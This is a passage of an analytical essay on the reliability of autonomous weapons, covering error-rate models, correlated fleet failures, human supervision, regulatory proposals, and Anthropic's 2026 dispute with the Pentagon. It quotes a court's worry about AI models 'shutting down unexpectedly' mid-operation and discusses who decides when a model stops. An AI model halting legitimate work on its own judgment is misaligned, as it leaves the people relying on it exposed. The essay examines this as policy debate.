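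Ramos nevertheless wants people to keep the decision, arguing that close combat demands judgement that more data and computing power cannot supply. The story only partly supports this, since human judgement failed. It better supports Ramos's other suggestion that an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Ramos also did something a machine cannot do, by immediately telling a commander that Ramos had made the decision and was responsible for it.

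Whether a machine beats a real soldier depends on how often unfamiliar situations come up. Suppose a machine picks the wrong target in 1 per cent of familiar situations and 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while a soldier does so in 5 and 10 per cent. If a share u of all situations is unfamiliar, the machine makes fewer mistakes when

0.01(1 − u) + 0.40u < 0.05(1 − u) + 0.10u

which means when u is below about 12 per cent. The rates are invented, but with any rates like these, Arkin could be right about a quiet front and wrong about the first week of a new war. An army can't know in advance which it will get.

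A third option is for the machine to handle the familiar cases and pass the rest to a person. The table is based on the assumption that 10 per cent of situations are unfamiliar. In the third row, the machine's detector catches 40 per cent of those and mistakenly passes on 5 per cent of the familiar ones. That is slightly better than the average detector performed in the tests by Li and colleagues.

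| Who decides | Wrong target chosen |
|---|---|
| Soldier alone | 5.5% |
| Machine alone | 4.9% |
| Machine, with a soldier deciding the cases it flags | 3.9% |
| The same, with a perfect detector | 1.9% |

The unsupervised machine passes Arkin's test here because it does better than the soldier. But it makes more mistakes than it would with a soldier's help, and more than twice as many as it would with both that help and perfect self-assessment. These figures overstate the benefit of supervision, since they assume that the soldier really looks at each flagged case and has no automation bias.

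When supervision is possible, an unsupervised weapon should be compared with a supervised one. When jamming rules that out, an army should compare the weapon with whatever it would do otherwise, which might be to use a drone steered through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block, or to shell the whole village. A drone that picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time could be more humane than the shelling. But the army may also be able to hold off, and the comparison should include that option, because almost any weapon looks good without it.

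### A thousand weapons with one blind spot

Average error rates don't show whether failures will happen together, which is more likely with software than with people. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, warned that a flaw in one weapon may exist in every other weapon of the same type. Large numbers of an army's weapons could then fail at the same moment.

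Suppose 1,000 weapons each make one decision a day and err 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will average 10 errors a day, with between roughly 4 and 17 on 95 per cent of days and more than 25 less than once in 10,000 days. Suppose instead that all their errors come from one shared blind spot, triggered by conditions that arise on 1 per cent of days. The average is still 10 errors a day, but all 1,000 weapons err on the same day, about once every 100 days.

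Real fleets fall somewhere in between. If p is the error rate, n the number of weapons and ρ the correlation between any two weapons' errors, then

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

With n = 1,000 weapons and an error probability of p = 0.01 for each, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 3 when the correlation ρ is 0 and about 99 when ρ is 1. A correlation of only 0.05 raises it to 22, seven times the figure for independent weapons. Failures can therefore cluster badly even among weapons that differ in some respects.

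Clustered failures are also harder to discover in time. If errors were independent, an army would see about ten on the first day and could withdraw the weapon. With the shared blind spot, the army has a 74 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 30 days and would probably conclude that the weapon was excellent. An enemy who finds the blind spot first can also choose the day the weapons fail.

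People can also fail together. One false report can mislead a whole headquarters, and the three sources that Ramos trusted all supported the wrong conclusion. But soldiers differ in training, experience and temperament, so one may refuse or ask a question, whereas copies of a program given the same input will usually produce the same output. Scharre's example overstates the danger in some respects. A blind spot for combine harvesters affects only the drones that meet one, so a mass failure would require the whole fleet to encounter the same thing at once, such as a dust storm or a new decoy. Once engineers have found the flaw, they can fix every copy with one update.

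Armies can limit the damage from a shared blind spot by launching weapons in groups. If a unit with 1,000 drones launches 50 at a time and checks the results before launching more, the blind spot causes at most 50 wrong attacks instead of 1,000. People then supervise the fleet as a whole, though not each drone. This requires a way to see what each group hit and enough time to check before launching the next.

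### How much harm is too much?

The fifth claim is the hardest to settle because it involves a value judgement as well as facts. Every weapon sometimes kills the wrong people, and an army that gives up a useful one may lose soldiers or territory. Defenders can also argue that limits lower u, that testing lowers f, and that both will improve. But even a long run of successful trials doesn't show how a weapon will perform in conditions the testers left out.

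The harm may extend beyond the people a weapon hits. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a system on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. A human commander could make the same mistake, but might call headquarters before firing. Such a mistake could start a war, so even a low error rate is not very reassuring.

Cummings reaches the broadest conclusion, that governments and other organisations should prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon. The ban would last until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have access to real-world test facilities. It would also cover weapons under human supervision, because Cummings thinks generative AI is not ready for weapons even as an assistive tool.

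Much of the evidence is out of date. Cummings cites studies in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, produced a successful plan in about 12 per cent of attempts and hallucinated at rates of 28.6 per cent in scientific writing and 58 per cent in legal analysis. Models that can now do research mathematics score far higher on planning. The condition for lifting the ban holds up better, because it depends on whether anyone can predict the errors, and a system that errs less often isn't necessarily easier to predict. Cummings's comparison with drones also still has some force. Military drones went through 30 years of development before the Predator first deployed in 1995, whereas generative AI had no military development period.

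The scope of the ban is odd, however. It covers only generative AI, but two of Cummings's best examples, self-driving cars that brake for obstacles that aren't there and a drone that mistakes a truck for a tank, come from conventional computer vision. Those conventional networks are also more likely than generative AI to be choosing targets on a small drone. Cummings does say that the record of self-driving cars raises serious questions about using any AI for targeting, but the formal proposal would not ban all of it.

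Cummings also concedes that every proposal of this kind faces a problem, because learned systems are too unreliable to use in weapons without close supervision, but engineers can't make them reliable without exposing them to the real world. Robotaxi companies solved this by testing on public streets, and state regulators accepted the risk to the public. Cummings argues that nobody could justify doing the same with weapons, and wants a national research programme on hallucinations as well as the test ranges.

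Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one of whom works at the US Army War College, want regulation based on how a system behaves. Their rules would cover any system that contributes to decisions about lethal force and needs machine learning to function, if relying on machine learning brings risks such as failing in unfamiliar places. The rules would apply whether the system attacks by itself or only advises, and whether or not a human oversees it.

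This approach fits the events of 2026 better than a rule about autonomy alone. The researchers' list of military AI systems includes both Maven and Lavender, although a person approves the strikes. The approach also avoids arguments over whether a weapon is "fully" autonomous. But it covers so much, from a drone's warhead to a staff officer's planning tool, that regulators would still have to decide how strict to be with each.

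### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a statement refusing to let the Pentagon use the company's models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. He wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, and that the guardrails the weapons need don't exist yet. He did not oppose the weapons in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

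This is essentially the argument above, limited to today's frontier models, so it doesn't directly cover the small recognition networks on drones. The statement contains no reliability data, but the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed later that year are better evidence for its position than anything in the statement.

The line Anthropic drew also leaves out intelligence analysis and operational planning, and Amodei wrote with approval that the military already used Claude for both. The errors about the Chinese ship and the Minab school arose at those stages, and keeping a person in charge of the final decision was not enough to prevent them. The reports on the ship do not name the chatbot.

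The Pentagon said it would contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the new contract language in January, met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

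OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government first punished Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

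Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

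That concern is real, as it is with a ship's defences, because a model that stops in the middle of an operation may leave soldiers exposed. But it is about who should decide when a model stops, and it does not show that Claude could choose targets accurately. The appeals court was deciding whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully, not whether frontier AI is reliable enough for weapons.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

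### Missiles at sea and people on foot

The five claims make a much weaker case against some weapons than others. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles over empty sea rarely encounters anything unfamiliar, and there may be nobody nearby to hit by mistake. If a sailor can also switch it off, almost no case against it remains. Ramos, who opposes autonomous weapons in ground combat, accepts that they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace.

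Even this concession is slightly too broad. The ship's gun is safe because the space around it is empty, and a weapon isn't safe just because it is defensive or fires at targets in the sky. Defensive systems fired on both the Tornado and the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down.

A drone that hunts tanks is an intermediate case. If a small fleet operates under a short time limit in an area that civilians left weeks ago, the expected number of wrongful attacks could be lower than with artillery. Using the same drone over farmland at harvest time would worsen nearly every factor in that estimate.

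The argument is strongest for attacks on people. Ramos describes a child crouched by a roadside who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. If the picture doesn't show which, no amount of training on similar pictures will help a weapon tell. An unsupervised weapon with poor self-assessment would sometimes attack such a child with high confidence. One with excellent self-assessment would assign low confidence to its classification and hold fire, but this would happen so often that few armies would want to buy it.
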